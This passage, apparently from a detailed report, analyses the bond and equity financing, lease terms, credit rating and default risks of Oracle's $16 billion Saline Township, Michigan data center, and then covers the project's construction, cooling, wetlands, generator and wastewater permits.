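| Bonds bought by PIMCO's funds | About $10 billion | 61% |
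| Bonds bought by other investors | About $4 billion | 25% |
| Equity from Blackstone's funds | About $2 billion | 12% |
| Equity from Related Digital | About $0.3 billion (the remainder) | 2% |

The $14 billion is the most reliable figure because Paul Hastings gives it when describing its work for the banks. The amounts for PIMCO and Blackstone come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Related Digital has not disclosed its contribution, so the table lists the remainder as its share.

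### Why the total is both $16 billion and $16.3 billion

The companies announced a $16 billion campus. The higher figure comes from a term sheet, a summary of the proposed deal, that Bloomberg saw about two weeks before the sale. The term sheet listed about 15 percent equity and the rest in bonds, according to GMT8 Press' *Pacific Investment Management Company intends to sell a portion of the assets* (2026).

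Fifteen percent of $16.3 billion is $2.45 billion, close to the $2.3 billion, or 14 percent, left after subtracting the bonds from the total. If Blackstone put in exactly $2 billion, Related Digital contributed between $300 million and $450 million. But Blackstone's figure is also rounded, so Related Digital's contribution could easily be a couple of hundred million dollars higher or lower.

The $16 billion figure is probably the $16.3 billion total rounded down. If it were exact, the bonds and Blackstone's $2 billion would leave nothing for Related Digital, but the two firms announced that both were committing equity. The Next Web attributes about $2 billion to the two firms combined, which leaves $300 million of its $16.3 billion total unexplained.

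The sponsors have committed money to the project, but they have not said whether they agreed to pay it all in before the lenders, in step with them, or after them. Bondholders are safest if the sponsors pay first, because the sponsors then have money to lose from the start.

### Pricing on April 24, closing on April 30

The term sheet gave April 17 as the expected completion date. The bonds were priced a week later, on April 24. Pricing fixes the terms and commits investors to buy, but they pay only at closing.

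The announcement that the sponsors had "secured" the financing went out at 8:10 p.m. Eastern time that day, though closing was still subject to customary conditions. The final purchase orders for fitting out the buildings were also pending when KBRA (2026) published its preliminary rating that day. The project had placed those orders by May 1, when KBRA issued the final rating.

The deal had closed the day before, on April 30, according to Gibson Dunn. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Related Digital on Lease and Financing* (2026) also distinguishes the closing from the announcement. Kirkland advised the developer on both the lease and the bonds, which need compatible terms because the rent repays the debt.

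### A sale to institutions only

The four banks resold the campus's bonds under Rule 144A. A US company that offers bonds to the public must normally register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission and publish a prospectus. Rule 144A exempts resales to large institutions, generally those with at least $100 million invested in securities. Individuals can't buy the bonds directly in these resales, though they may own some through a fund.

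The exemption saves time, but it means there is no public prospectus giving the rent, the construction budget and the exact repayment dates. Most public information about the terms comes from a rating agency, law firms advertising their work, and people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The exemption also limits who can buy the bonds, which can make them harder to resell, so investors may want a slightly higher yield.

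No bonds existed yet on April 9, so PIMCO had not provided any money, although GMT8 Press wrote that day that PIMCO wanted to sell part of the $14 billion it had "provided".

### The cost of the debt

The bonds sold at 98.75, or $987.50 for each $1,000 of par. The issuer received $13.825 billion before fees but owes interest and principal on the full $14 billion. The $175 million discount gives buyers a small extra return.

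The issuer pays only interest for the first six years and then repays the principal over 13 years, according to Rallies' *Pimco May Sell Part of Oracle’s $14B Data Center Debt*, a stock-news summary of the terms. These periods add up to 19 years, but the summary gives a maturity of 19.5 years. Rounding or an irregular first period could explain the difference.

The exact payments are private. The illustration below assumes annual payments that are equal over the last 13 years, as with an ordinary mortgage. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

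| Year | Interest | Principal | Total payment | Debt remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 (each year) | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 | 14.00 |
| 7 | 1.05 | 0.67 | 1.72 | 13.33 |
| 14 | 0.61 | 1.12 | 1.72 | 6.97 |
| 19 | 0.12 | 1.60 | 1.72 | 0 |

On this schedule, the issuer would pay $6.3 billion of interest in the first six years and $8.4 billion in the next 13, for a total of $14.7 billion, slightly more than it borrowed. If the missing half-year is also interest-only, the total rises by $525 million. A buyer who paid 98.75 and held the bonds to maturity would earn a yield of about 7.65 percent.

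The bondholders receive only interest for the first six years. Repayment of principal starts in year seven, in about 2032, and raises the annual payment by 64 percent. About half of the principal is still outstanding in 2040. OpenAI's five-year agreement with Oracle may have ended before repayment starts. The interest-only period therefore makes the bondholders more dependent on Oracle's financial health in the 2030s and 2040s, which is much harder to predict.

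Waiting six years to start repayment also costs the issuer roughly $2 billion in extra interest. If it had started at once, with equal payments over 19 years, it would have paid about $1.41 billion a year, and the interest would have totaled $12.7 billion.

Some delay was unavoidable, because the buildings won't produce rent until they are finished. KBRA expects the contractor to finish them in stages between December 2026 and January 2028. Interest from the closing to the end of that period comes to about $1.8 billion, although rent on the first buildings may cover part of it. Construction lenders commonly let a borrower pay early interest out of the borrowed money, so some of the $16.3 billion is probably going back to the bondholders as interest.

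The interest will exceed the principal, as The Next Web says. The Next Web also concludes that the financing makes sense only if the campus "generates revenue from day one", but no financing for an unbuilt data center could meet that condition.

The interest-only period also runs for about four years after the last building is due. That could let Oracle pay lower rent at first, or let the sponsors take out more cash early on. The lease would show which, but it is private.

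### Small equity, large swings

The sponsors put in about $2.3 billion and control a campus that costs seven times as much. A small percentage change in the campus's value therefore produces a much larger percentage gain or loss on their investment.

The table shows the sponsors' result if they sell the finished campus before repaying any of the $14 billion, and compares it with the result for more cautious owners who paid half of the $16.3 billion themselves.

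| Sale price compared with cost | Sponsors with $2.3 billion of equity | Owners with $8.15 billion of equity |
|---|---|---|
| 20% higher | Gain 142% | Gain 40% |
| 10% higher | Gain 71% | Gain 20% |
| 10% lower | Lose 71% | Lose 20% |
| 20% lower | Lose everything | Lose 40% |

A fall of 14 percent is enough for the sponsors to lose their entire investment. After a fall of 20 percent, the sale would also leave the bondholders almost $1 billion short.

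If the sponsors keep the campus, their income depends on how far the rent exceeds the debt payments. KBRA expects the issuer's cash to average 1.14 times those payments. If that ratio is the same every year and the sponsors receive nothing for the first two years, while the contractor is building, they would collect about $150 million a year through year six and $240 million a year after that.

If the campus were worthless once the issuer had repaid the bonds, the sponsors would have earned only about 4.4 percent a year, well below the bondholders' 7.65 percent, despite taking more risk. If they could sell the campus then for $8 billion, about half what it cost, their return would be around 11 percent.

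These figures leave out taxes and any development fees, which could matter a lot to Related Digital because it seems to have invested little equity. The sponsors can hardly be investing only for what is left of the rent, so they must expect the campus to be worth a lot in 2045, or plan to sell or refinance it long before then.

### The premium over Oracle's own bonds

In early April, Oracle's own 4.125 percent bonds due in 2045 traded at 70.2 percent of face value and yielded 6.98 percent, according to BondbloX. The campus's bonds yielded about two-thirds of a percentage point more when they were issued.

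Rallies gives a larger gap, slightly over one point, because it compares them with Oracle bonds due in April 2040.

The 2040 bonds are the better match, even though they mature five years earlier. Oracle repays an ordinary corporate bond in one sum at the end, while the campus's issuer repays gradually. In the illustration above, the average dollar of principal is repaid 14 years after the sale, in April 2040. Investors usually want a higher yield for waiting longer, so the 2045 comparison makes the campus's premium look too small. Both gaps are approximate because Oracle's bond prices could have moved between early April and the sale.

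One extra percentage point of interest on $14 billion costs $140 million a year at first and nearly $2 billion over the life of the debt. This is roughly the added cost of having the issuer borrow instead of Oracle. Oracle would bear it if the rent was set to cover the actual cost of the debt, but the sponsors would if Oracle and Related Digital had already fixed the rent.

Buyers had good reasons to demand the premium. The issuer's data center was still being built, while Oracle was already collecting revenue from customers around the world. Fewer investors were permitted to buy the campus's bonds than Oracle's own. Many of those investors already owned plenty of Oracle debt and, like the banks, risked depending too heavily on one company. Barbuscia and colleagues put Oracle's bonds in the main US corporate index at about $120 billion.

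### Louisiana and Nevada

PIMCO's previous large data center deal, for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, is the closest comparison. PIMCO's funds were the majority investors in that $27.3 billion bond sale in October 2025, according to Clifford Chance (2025), which advised them. A third bond sale, which closed at about the same time as Michigan's, financed a much smaller data center in Storey County, Nevada. Fleet Data Centers is developing it, according to Cahill (2026), the law firm for the banks that placed the bonds.

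| | Michigan | Louisiana | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $14 billion | $27.3 billion | $4.585 billion |
| Coupon | 7.5% | 6.581% | 6.5% |
| Issue price | 98.75 | 100 | Not announced |
| Final maturity | 2045 | 2049 | 2031 |

The Louisiana bonds yielded about 1.1 percentage points less than Michigan's, although they run four years longer. Equity also made up a smaller share of the Louisiana financing, about 8 percent compared with 14 percent in Michigan. Blue Owl invested $2.5 billion alongside the $27.3 billion of debt, according to TipRanks' *A Behind-the-Scenes Look at How Meta Raised $30 Billion*.

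The main difference is the company paying the rent. The Louisiana bonds are rated A+, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. KBRA rated Michigan's BBB, four steps lower, though the two agencies may judge such deals somewhat differently. Fortune (2025) attributed the A+ to Meta's backing for the project. Meta also owns 20 percent of the project and promised to cover some of the investors' losses if the company left, while Oracle is only a tenant in Michigan.

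Some of the gap may reflect a change in US government bond yields during the six months between the two sales. The Louisiana bonds were priced to yield 2.25 percentage points more than government bonds. A similar figure for Michigan would separate the effect of government yields from differences between the companies, but no report seems to have given one.

Meta probably paid more than it had to. Its bonds rose above 110 cents on the dollar within about a week, giving PIMCO a paper profit of roughly $2 billion on a holding of about $18 billion, according to The Real Deal's *Pimco rakes in $2B windfall on Meta’s data center debt* (2025). A rise that large means other investors would have accepted a much lower yield. The gap between the yields the market required for Meta's promise and for Oracle's may therefore have been wider than the gap between the coupons.

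The Nevada bonds have the lowest coupon but mature after about five years. Their buyers therefore take much less risk on what AI computing will be worth in the 2040s, but the owner will probably have to refinance in 2031. If Related Digital had got the shorter debt it first wanted, at Nevada's coupon, the issuer would have saved $140 million a year. However, investors might not have accepted the same rate on three times as much debt.

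Nevada's lower coupon does not seem to come from more cautious borrowing. The Nevada bonds come to about $20 million for each of the data center's 230 megawatts of utility capacity, while Michigan's come to about $10 million for each megawatt in the campus's power contract. Cahill calls the Nevada project "turnkey", meaning ready to use, so its cost may include equipment that Oracle will install at its own expense in Michigan.

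### Two prices that remain private

The sponsors can repay the bonds early, but the price of doing so, which could greatly affect their profit, is not public. If the campus is finished and full and new lenders accept 6.5 percent, refinancing $14 billion would save $140 million a year. That would almost double the roughly $150 million a year that the sponsors collect in the early years of the illustration above.

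If the bonds allow repayment at 103 cents on the dollar, the sponsors would have to pay bondholders an extra $420 million, equal to three years of savings from refinancing. Many bonds instead have a "make-whole" clause, which requires the borrower to compensate investors for most or all of the interest they lose. Such a clause would remove most of the benefit of refinancing. The protection PIMCO negotiated, reported by Advisor Perspectives (2026), may well be similar, at least for the first several years.

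PIMCO's purchase price is also private and may have been below 98.75. PIMCO was the anchor investor in both Michigan and Louisiana, and it bought at a clear discount to the official issue price, according to people cited by Bloomberg and summarized by 杨 in *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌*. On a $10 billion purchase, each cent off the dollar would save $100 million.

If PIMCO paid 97, for example, its yield would be about 7.87 percent instead of 7.65. The issuer would have raised $13.65 billion from the whole sale, $175 million less than the official price implies, unless someone else paid for the discount.

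Such a discount would be easy to justify, because PIMCO's commitment made it easier to sell the rest of the bonds. But it would mean the other investors paid more than PIMCO for the same bonds.

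## What secures the bonds: the lease, the guarantees and the rating

The bondholders have first claim on the campus, but half-built data halls would sell for far less than $14 billion. The bondholders are protected mainly by Oracle's promise to pay rent, along with several arrangements for finishing the buildings. The leases and guarantees are private, so most of what is known about them comes from the rating agency KBRA.

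KBRA rated the notes BBB with a stable outlook, meaning it did not expect to change the rating soon. BBB is the second-lowest investment-grade rating, and many insurers and pension funds keep most of their bonds in the investment-grade range.

### What Oracle has promised

Oracle America Cloud Services has four leases, presumably one for the core building and one for each data hall. Its parent, Oracle Corporation, guarantees all four. Without that guarantee, Oracle could let the subsidiary fail, and the issuer would have a claim only on whatever the subsidiary owned. The guarantee covers the leases, not the bonds, so Oracle would owe the bondholders nothing if the issuer collected all its rent and still couldn't pay them.

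Rent starts on a date fixed in each lease, and Oracle can't terminate a lease on the grounds that Related Digital delivered a building late. The leases also last long enough for the rent to repay the notes in full, so the bondholders don't need Oracle to renew. KBRA's announcement doesn't give the length of the leases, but Advisor Perspectives reported that PIMCO had insisted on bonds that matched it, so the leases probably run until about 2045.

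The issuer has no duty to maintain anything once construction is finished, although under some triple-net leases the landlord still maintains the roof and the structure. KBRA also expected the leases to contain no service level agreements, which are promises about matters such as reliable power and cooling that often let tenants reduce their rent if the landlord breaks them. If a cooling failure closed a data hall for a month, Oracle would presumably still owe that month's rent.

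Oracle has "limited" rights to end the leases or reduce the rent, but KBRA does not list them. Leases commonly include such rights in case a fire destroys the building or the government takes the land, and KBRA names both events as possible reasons for a downgrade.

Oracle may sublet the buildings, but it needs the issuer's written consent to transfer a lease to any company other than an Oracle affiliate. This restriction keeps Oracle from passing its rent obligation to a financially weaker company.

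The leases favor the landlord partly because lenders had objected to Oracle's first terms. Oracle agreed to revise some of them, according to BondbloX.

### Getting the buildings finished

Walbridge, the contractor, has agreed to a guaranteed maximum price, which is not public. The contractor normally bears any cost above such a maximum, unless the owner changes the design or another exception applies.

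The issuer buys some equipment itself and has Walbridge install it. A contractor's maximum price doesn't normally protect the owner if that equipment becomes more expensive, but KBRA says the project had procured all of it by April.

The budget also includes a contingency of about 12.4 percent for unexpected costs. That would be roughly $2 billion if KBRA's "project budget" means the whole $16.3 billion, and less if it excludes items such as interest.

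KBRA estimated that replacing Walbridge would cost between 7 and 13 percent of the guaranteed maximum price. An untouched contingency would very likely cover even the top of that range. It would fall short only if Walbridge's contract made up more than 95 percent of the budget, which also includes land and the equipment the issuer buys. Late in construction, though, the project might already have spent much of the contingency on other problems.

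The Related Companies, the developer's parent, has guaranteed that construction will be completed. KBRA calls this guarantee "limited" without fully explaining the word. The guarantee applies only during construction and apparently covers only the completion of the buildings, so Related would not have to repay the bonds if Oracle defaulted in 2035. The guarantee may also be capped, but neither Related nor KBRA has published a maximum amount. KBRA mentions no guarantee from Blackstone, whose funds supplied most of the equity.

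### A 12 percent margin

KBRA expects the issuer's cash to average 1.14 times its debt payments, slightly more than the 1.13 in its preliminary rating. At that average, cash could fall by about 12 percent and still cover the payments, but the margin may be smaller in some years. If the ratio were 1.05 in one year, for example, a 5 percent fall would leave too little cash to cover that year's payments.

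Lenders to ordinary apartment or office buildings commonly want a ratio of 1.25 or more, because tenants move out and owners have to pay for repairs. The campus has a single tenant that pays nearly all the costs, so its cash flow is unlikely to slip by 5 or 10 percent. A margin of 12 percent is enough if Oracle's rent is nearly certain. Oracle will probably pay almost all of it, but if it went bankrupt it might pay none, and even a margin of 30 percent would then hardly help.

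The same ratio can go with a much better rating. In July 2026, KBRA (2026) gave an A+, four steps above BBB, to $3.25 billion of loans for QTS, a data center company that also has Blackstone as a sponsor. The loans' average ratio during the initial leases was 1.13, and full repayment depends on tenants extending their leases, a weakness the Michigan notes don't have. But QTS had already finished its 12 data centers in five areas and leased them to several technology companies with investment-grade ratings. The higher rating must therefore come mostly from the tenants, the finished buildings and the variety of sites.

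### Why the rating depends on Oracle

The bondholders lent to the issuer and can't demand the $14 billion from Oracle. The Next Web's claim that they were not relying on Oracle's credit is true only in that sense.

The rent depends on Oracle's ability to pay, and KBRA's rating of the notes reflects that. KBRA could raise the rating if Oracle's credit improves after the campus opens, the only reason it gives for a possible upgrade. It could lower the rating if Oracle's credit worsens, construction is delayed, a weaker company replaces Walbridge, or changes to the pledged property reduce the cash available for debt payments.

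PIMCO, the largest bondholder, seems to agree. In its 2026 investment outlook, it favored lending against data centers that had "leases in place to investment grade tenants", Quartz reported. Other investors also react to news about the tenant. When Oracle sent its force majeure notice about the New Mexico campus in September, spreads jumped on notes for data centers that Oracle is due to lease, then narrowed somewhat by the end of the day, according to Peck.

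According to Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), the tenant's credit and the guarantee behind the lease limit how high the bond can be rated, and agencies may rate it lower if the building is unfinished or the owner will need to refinance. If the tenant's support begins only when the rent does, the bonds can get a junk rating that reflects the project's own risks. The Michigan notes seem close to this case, since KBRA mentions no payments from Oracle during construction. They probably avoid a junk rating in large part because the rent starts on a fixed date.

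When KBRA rated the notes, Oracle, the tenant, had a BBB rating from S&P and the equivalent Baa2 from Moody's. KBRA rated the notes at the same level, apparently without lowering the rating because the buildings were unfinished.

In July S&P cut Oracle to BBB-, one step above junk, as Stanciuc reported in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (2026). Moody's kept its Baa2 rating in November, with a negative outlook, according to 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). KBRA's rating of the notes is now level with Moody's rating of Oracle and one step above S&P's. The campus secures the notes but not Oracle's ordinary bonds, so a rating slightly above Oracle's could be reasonable.

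KBRA does not appear to have changed its rating since May. Its publication list, *Project Finance and Infrastructure*, shows no action on the notes from late August to the end of October. No other agency seems to have published a rating for the notes.

Some commentators think Oracle's ratings are much too high. Koharki (2026) argues this about S&P's rating in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*. Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*, thinks Oracle deserves a rating about six steps lower, deep in junk. He warned in December 2025 that Oracle could fall to junk, and S&P now rates it one step above that. If Dubitsky is right, KBRA's BBB is also far too high, because the campus alone could not justify rating the bonds so far above Oracle.

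Investors have become more cautious too. Oracle's own $10 billion of notes in November carried coupons of 7 to 8.65 percent, for maturities from 2029 to 2046, according to 金融界's *甲骨文完成100亿美元票据定价 票面利率7.000%至8.650%* (2026). The highest coupon is more than a percentage point above the coupon on the campus's bonds.

### Who loses first

The table covers five things that could go wrong.

| Event | Who loses first | When bondholders miss payments |
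|---|---|---|
| A year's delay | The sponsors, then Oracle once rent is due | If Oracle can postpone the rent and the issuer runs out of spare money |
| A cost overrun | Walbridge or the sponsors, depending on the cause | If the contingency and Related's guarantee are too small |
| OpenAI doesn't pay Oracle | Oracle | If the loss leads Oracle to default |
| Oracle defaults | The sponsors | Soon afterward, unless Oracle keeps the lease or a new tenant replaces it |
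| The buildings are outdated in 2045 | The sponsors | Never, if Oracle has paid its rent |

Walbridge is due to finish the last building in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to ENR's *Oracle's $16B Michigan Data Center Secures Financing as Power Contracts Face Appeals*, or in January 2028, according to KBRA. A delay would immediately cost the sponsors money, because equipment and staff would be on the site for longer. KBRA reports a "substantial" cushion between the construction schedule and the lease timeline, but doesn't give its length. If construction ran a year late and the cushion were shorter than that, Oracle would start to owe rent on buildings it could not use. Rent that covered the interest 1.14 times would be about $100 million a month for the whole campus.

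Oracle would have a strong reason to try to avoid paying that. Its New Mexico lease is a useful comparison, although the terms may differ. A source told Reuters that Oracle can't terminate that lease under any circumstances and is responsible for the cost of the debt, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). Oracle pays a lower rent there during development and a higher one after completion, and its force majeure notice would let it pay the lower rent for longer. The owner, Blue Owl, would still get the higher rent for the full planned period, but later. If the source is right, the notice threatens Blue Owl's profits much more than the interest owed to its lenders.

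KBRA does not say whether the Michigan leases have a similar force majeure clause. If Oracle postponed all the rent for a year, the issuer would need another $1.05 billion for interest, about half of the original contingency. Even if bondholders received every payment, a delay might lead KBRA to lower the rating, which could reduce the market value of their bonds.

The project could be delayed even if Walbridge finished on time, because the state's approval of the power contracts is under appeal. Oracle's subsidiary is the customer in those contracts, so Oracle would probably bear the cost of waiting for power. The source said that securing power is Oracle's responsibility in New Mexico.

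If the campus cost $1.5 billion more than planned because Walbridge had underestimated the labor it needed, Walbridge should have to pay the excess under the guaranteed maximum price. If the overrun came from a design change by Related Digital, the money would come from the contingency. The sponsors would bear that loss, because they would otherwise probably have kept whatever remained of the contingency or contributed less equity.

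The worst case for the bondholders is a cost overrun large enough to bankrupt Walbridge, the contractor. Most contractors would struggle to absorb an overrun of $1.5 billion. If Walbridge failed, the issuer would need the contingency to hire a replacement. If the contingency ran out, Related would have to pay under its guarantee, up to any limit the guarantee has. After that, the bondholders might have to choose between lending more and owning an unfinished campus.

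If OpenAI doesn't pay Oracle, Oracle still owes the same rent, so Oracle's shareholders would lose first. Dubitsky writes that "OpenAI is essentially renting Oracle's investment-grade rating", which describes this campus well. Investors would have demanded a much higher return for a 19-year promise from OpenAI.

If OpenAI failed, Oracle could sell the computing power to other customers or sublet the buildings. The sponsors and the bondholders would still receive their money, but from a weaker tenant. OpenAI accounts for about 45 percent of Oracle's contracted revenue, so the rating agencies would probably downgrade Oracle, and KBRA might then downgrade the notes.

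An Oracle default is the event bondholders have most reason to fear. The issuer would miss its debt payments once it used up any reserves. The sponsors would stop receiving any surplus, and they could lose their entire $2.3 billion if the bondholders took the campus.

Oracle's guarantee would be worth much less in bankruptcy than it appears. US bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt company abandon a lease and caps the landlord's claim for future rent, generally at one to three years' worth. If Oracle went bankrupt and abandoned the campus in 2034, with 11 years left on the leases, the cap would be about 20 months of rent, or roughly $3.2 billion. The issuer would still owe about $12.6 billion if it had repaid principal on the schedule in the earlier illustration. It would also have to share whatever Oracle had left with Oracle's other unsecured creditors.

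A bankrupt Oracle might keep the leases, and would then have to pay the rent in full. It would keep them if the campus earned more than it cost to run. The bondholders are therefore in the most danger if Oracle fails because computing has become cheap or demand for AI has collapsed, since the campus they would then have to rely on would also be worth less.

They would also have a hard time using the campus for anything else. Apart from the data center, the land is zoned for farming, and the owner must restore it to a natural state if the data center stands unused for five years. A new tenant would have to bring its own chips and either take over the power contract from Oracle's subsidiary or negotiate a new one with DTE. Until a new tenant moved in, the owner would have to pay the taxes, insurance and maintenance that Oracle pays under the leases.

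Investors see a real possibility that Oracle will default. On November 12, a credit default swap on Oracle's debt, a contract that pays out if the company defaults, cost about 3 percent of the covered amount per year, according to Dubitsky. Under the common assumption that creditors would lose 60 percent of their money in a default, that price implies a 5 percent chance of default each year, or more than 20 percent over five years. The real chance is probably lower, because sellers of these contracts also want a profit for taking the risk, but it is still uncomfortably high for investors who need Oracle to pay for two decades.

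If the buildings are outdated in 2045, the sponsors would bear the loss, because Oracle's rent should have repaid the bonds by then. That loss could be large, since much of the sponsors' expected profit depends on the campus still being valuable when the leases end.

KBRA warns in its research on data center leases that this risk may be greater when the tenant controls long-term maintenance and upgrades. Oracle has little reason to replace an old cooling system in 2043 if it plans to leave in 2045, and its landlord has no duty to replace it.

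In Louisiana, Meta can leave before the bonds mature, which is why PIMCO needed Meta's promise to cover some losses. The QTS lenders are exposed too, because they need tenants to extend their leases. KBRA says it could downgrade the QTS loans if new technology reduced demand for the data centers, but it gives no such warning about the Michigan notes.

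## Construction, water and the neighbors, from November 2025

Published accounts give different dates for the start of building because they refer to different stages of the work. KBRA says construction began in November 2025. Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026) reported on April 25, 2026, that "major construction" was underway. Obando (2026), in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*, put the groundbreaking in June.

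The developer wanted to start even earlier, according to state emails that Hoffman (2026) published in *Did Whitmer Push Saline Data Center Without Proper Permits?*, an article in the partisan outlet Michigan Enjoyer. In August 2025, three weeks before the township board voted on the rezoning, an official at the Michigan Department of Environment, Great Lakes, and Energy (EGLE) told the developer's lobbyists that grading could begin on parts of the site that the agency did not regulate, but at the developer's own risk, because EGLE had not decided on the permits. One lobbyist, Patrick Harrington, accepted the risk and said work had to begin in October to keep to the schedule.

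KBRA's November date probably marks the start of grading and other site preparation. Related Digital did not have permission to fill wetlands until January 16, 2026, and it said in December that it expected full construction to start in the first quarter. February is a reasonable guess for the start of major construction, but the companies do not seem to have announced a date. Governor Whitmer and the project's leaders tossed dirt at a ceremonial groundbreaking on June 1, months after work had begun, as WEMU's *Developers of Saline Township data center promise to be good neighbors* (2026) noted.

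By mid-July, cranes rose above the tall fences around the site (Coster and Volcovici, 2026, *Americans are angry about data centers. Politicians are feeling the pressure*). KBRA expected the four buildings to be substantially complete, meaning usable with only minor work left, between December 2026 and January 2028. The core building may be finished first, since KBRA numbers it Building 1.

There appear to be no reports that Related Digital had handed over a building by early December 2026. The first completion was due sometime that month, so this does not mean the project is late.

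### How the cooling works

Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so at full power the campus will have to remove nearly 1.4 gigawatts of heat.

Many data centers remove heat by running warm water through a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away. Each gallon that evaporates removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a campus this size would need roughly 13 million gallons a day at full power if it relied entirely on evaporation. The operator has to replace that water constantly and drain some of what remains, because evaporation leaves minerals behind.

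The Saline Township campus will use a closed-loop cooling system, which works much like a car's radiator. Pumps move water through sealed pipes to collect heat from the equipment. In a typical system, the heat then passes to outdoor coils cooled by fans, and the water returns to the equipment. Because the water stays in the pipes, the operator fills the system once and then replaces only small losses and, occasionally, old coolant. Oracle described its system to WJR (2026) as "closed-loop, non-evaporative" with a one-time fill, but it does not seem to have published how much water that takes.

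People at the campus will still use 10,000 to 20,000 gallons of water a day, Related Digital vice president Jonathan Furman said at a state hearing in December 2025, according to Planet Detroit (2025). Related Digital compares this to an office building's water use. Even the higher figure is less than 0.2 percent of what evaporative cooling could require.

As Tim Bruneau, an opponent of the project, had pointed out, cooling without evaporation uses more electricity, mostly for fans and chillers. Neither company appears to have published the difference, but the power figures allow a rough estimate. The power contract exceeds KBRA's 974 megawatts for computing by 409 megawatts, which has to cover cooling, lighting and electrical losses. If the campus were as efficient as Epoch AI assumes a Google or Amazon site to be, it would need about 214 megawatts less for the same computers. Cooling probably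 doesn't account for that whole gap, so avoiding evaporation might add up to about 200 megawatts on the hottest days. It would take much less extra power in a Michigan winter, when cold air does most of the cooling.

Chemicals become concentrated mainly in evaporative cooling systems, where water evaporates and leaves a stronger solution behind. Water doesn't evaporate from a sealed loop, and the operator doesn't need to drain it routinely. Some opponents think the data center's closed loop will still pollute the Saline River. Bruneau said in WDET's *Public meeting to discuss permits for Saline data center, impact on wetlands* that repeated circulation concentrates glycol, rust inhibitors and nitrates, which would eventually reach the river.

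A leak could still do harm, because the coolant contains glycol and rust inhibitors from the start. Furman said each building would have storage tanks to catch leaks, and that trucks would take the liquid away.

None of these figures include water for construction. Builders use water to mix concrete and control dust, and they may have to pump groundwater out of excavations. Pumping seems likely here, because the developer's wastewater engineer, Ted Erickson, told EGLE in August 2025 that the groundwater was high. There appear to be no published figures for how much water the builders have used or pumped out.

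### The wetlands permit

Related Digital asked EGLE for permission to destroy 10.48 acres of wetland and permanently alter 98 feet of an unnamed stream, according to Michigan State University's *Public Hearing for Proposed AI Data Center in Saline Township* (2025). It also wanted to install a culvert and three structures to release treated stormwater into the Saline River and other waterways. One would stand in the river's 100-year floodplain, which has a 1 percent chance of flooding in any year.

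The company offered to make up for the lost wetland by buying more than 15 acres of credits from a mitigation bank (Meerschaert, 2025, *EGLE gets earful during public hearing on Saline Township data center wetlands*). Such banks restore or create wetlands elsewhere and sell credits to developers.

EGLE held an online hearing on December 18, hours after the Michigan Public Service Commission approved the power contracts. About 180 people attended, and most of the several dozen who spoke opposed the permit. Alex Beauchamp of the environmental group Food & Water Watch called the project a "huge risk to the Saline River". Dylan Tremba, a Michigan resident, argued that wetlands take decades to mature and "can't simply be picked up and rebuilt somewhere else". Furman replied that the stormwater system would reduce the peak flow into the river during storms.

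EGLE issued the permit on January 16, less than three weeks after public comments closed. It allows the developer to destroy 9.12 acres of wetland and requires 13.68 acres of replacement wetland in the River Raisin watershed, which includes the Saline River, according to Planet Detroit (2026). The loss is 13 percent smaller than in the application, but the developer must still create one and a half acres for every acre lost.

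The extra half acre partly addresses Tremba's point, since it compensates for new wetlands working less well than old ones. But replacement wetland elsewhere in the watershed will not filter runoff or absorb floodwater at the site, so the developer's stormwater system has to do that. An inch of rain on the roofs of the three data halls alone comes to about a million gallons, so the system's design matters a great deal for the river.

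Hoffman suggests that Whitmer's administration rushed the project through. The governor's chief operating officer put Related executives in touch with EGLE's director on October 15, the day the court entered the consent judgment. EGLE staff had complained that the developer's consultants wanted decisions before providing a site plan or a full map of the wetlands. One official wrote that the agency's recommendations had been "generally overridden or ignored to this point".

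The emails show that the developer was in a hurry and had unusually good access to senior officials, but not that EGLE waived a legal requirement. The agency held a public hearing, and the final permit allowed less damage than the company had requested. However, the agency decided quickly after the comment period, which gives critics some reason to wonder how carefully it considered the objections.

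### Diesel generators

EGLE issued an air permit on January 13, 2026, for 14 diesel backup generators and a diesel fire pump. In October, the agency had given Related Digital a waiver to start installing the equipment at its own risk. The company had applied for the waiver two weeks after the township refused the rezoning, when it still had no permission to build a data center. Its spokesperson, Natalie Ravitz, later said the company had not needed the waiver because the permit came quickly.

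The equipment may emit about 35 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, well below the 250 tons at which the state would treat the campus as a major source. The developer says the generators will cover about 1 percent of the campus's power load, or roughly 14 megawatts.

This partly answers Kathryn Haushalter's fear that her children would breathe diesel exhaust whenever DTE cut power to the campus. The generators could still run during a cutoff, but they are far too small to power the computers, so they would pollute much less than diesel generators large enough to do so.

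### Wastewater and the Saline River

The campus also needs somewhere to send the wastewater from its restrooms and sinks. The developer considered disposing of it underground, but Erickson was "not hopeful" because of the high groundwater. In November 2025 Related Digital chose to treat the wastewater on site and release it into the river.

The January wetlands permit covered the outfall, the structure that would release the treated water. The company needed another permit for the discharge itself. Braddock (2026) reported on its request for that permit on July 31, 2026, in *Saline River at center of permit request tied to Oracle, OpenAI data*.

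KBRA had written on May 1 that the project had secured "all key permits", so it evidently did not consider this one key. That was probably reasonable, because the discharge would average 15,750 gallons a day by Hoffman's figure, and a few tanker trucks could carry that away if the state refused the permit.

The City of Saline, which has its own treatment plant downstream, wanted answers from EGLE before it approved the discharge, according to Meerschaert (2026), in *Saline wants answers from EGLE on proposed data center wastewater permit*. The most detailed comments came from a local conservation group, in the River Raisin Watershed Council's *Public Comment on Draft NPDES Permit No. MI0060445* (2026). The council did not oppose the campus, and it acknowledged that the closed loop avoids large withdrawals of water. It asked EGLE for a public hearing and stricter terms, including:

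- numeric limits on phosphorus, which feeds algae in Lake Erie
- limits on temperature, and on nitrogen where the river's condition calls for them
- regular tests of whether the discharge is toxic to aquatic life
- enforceable rules for containing coolant spills
- a bond to pay for long-term maintenance of the treatment system

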